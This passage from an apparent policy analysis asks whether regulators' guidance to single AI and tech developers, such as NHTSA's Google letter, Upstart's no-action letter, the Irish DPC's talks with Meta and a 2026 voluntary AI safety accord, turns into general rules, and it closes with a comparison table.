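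Some general commitments do exist. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, and concludes that the US will keep relying on self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards an industry standard but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

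The six companies accepted the same terms from the start, so the accord did not grow out of advice to one firm. But it could still come to work like a general rule. A "morally binding" promise can bind only in practice, for example if customers or investors begin to expect the audits from every developer. A smaller developer might then end up following terms that the White House agreed with six much larger companies.

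### Which answers spread, and which ones nobody remembers

The Google letter is the best example of an answer that directed attention to open rule-making. NHTSA could refuse to go further because many of its standards were specific. The DPC has applied a much vaguer test, which requires weighing a company's interests against the public's, and its view of one plan can easily become the starting point for the next. Its dealings with Meta led to a formal opinion from the Board, but the DPC set the detailed conditions in private talks with each company. The SEC's letters on "ordinary business" also filled in a vague standard. Upstart's letter neither directed attention to open rule-making nor filled in a vague standard, since it protected one model and ended when that model changed.

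These examples can't show how often advice to one AI developer turns into a general rule. People know about the Google letter because it was surprising and Google was famous. It is one of 16,517 interpretations in NHTSA's public archive, and many of the others may have affected only the person who asked. Similarly, the DPC's statements about Meta and LinkedIn cover only two companies' training plans, while the DPC discussed about 180 AI products with developers over five years.

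Answers probably spread less often than well-known cases suggest, because an answer is more likely to become well known if other firms care about it. But some influence is easy to miss, because a lawyer may reuse an obscure letter for years without mentioning it in public. A better test would be to take a random sample of old letters from an archive like NHTSA's and check how often later letters, rules and court decisions relied on them. This would be harder for AI, because much of the advice is recent or private.

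The table compares the cases.

| Case | What the developer wanted | What officials published | Who else used it | Did a general rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | To certify a car that no human could drive | The full reply, including refusals | The press reported it as a general rule | NHTSA said it would consider changing its definition of "driver" through open rule-making |
| Upstart, 2017–2022 | Protection from action by the CFPB over its AI credit model | An explanation of why the letter ended | The promise covered only Upstart | No, the letter lapsed; a separate circular reminded all lenders that the law applied to AI |
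| Meta, 2024–2025 | To train AI on public posts without asking for consent | A list of the changes Meta had made | Judges in Cologne | Partly, through a formal opinion, similar conditions for LinkedIn and general guidelines |
| Unnamed companies with AI agents, 2026 | To train AI on private messages | A statement that this breaks EU law | Too early to tell | Yes in practice, directly from private talks |
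| US testing of advanced models, 2026 | Not public | The framework's existence, but not its text | Not public | No published rule; six companies signed a separate voluntary accord |
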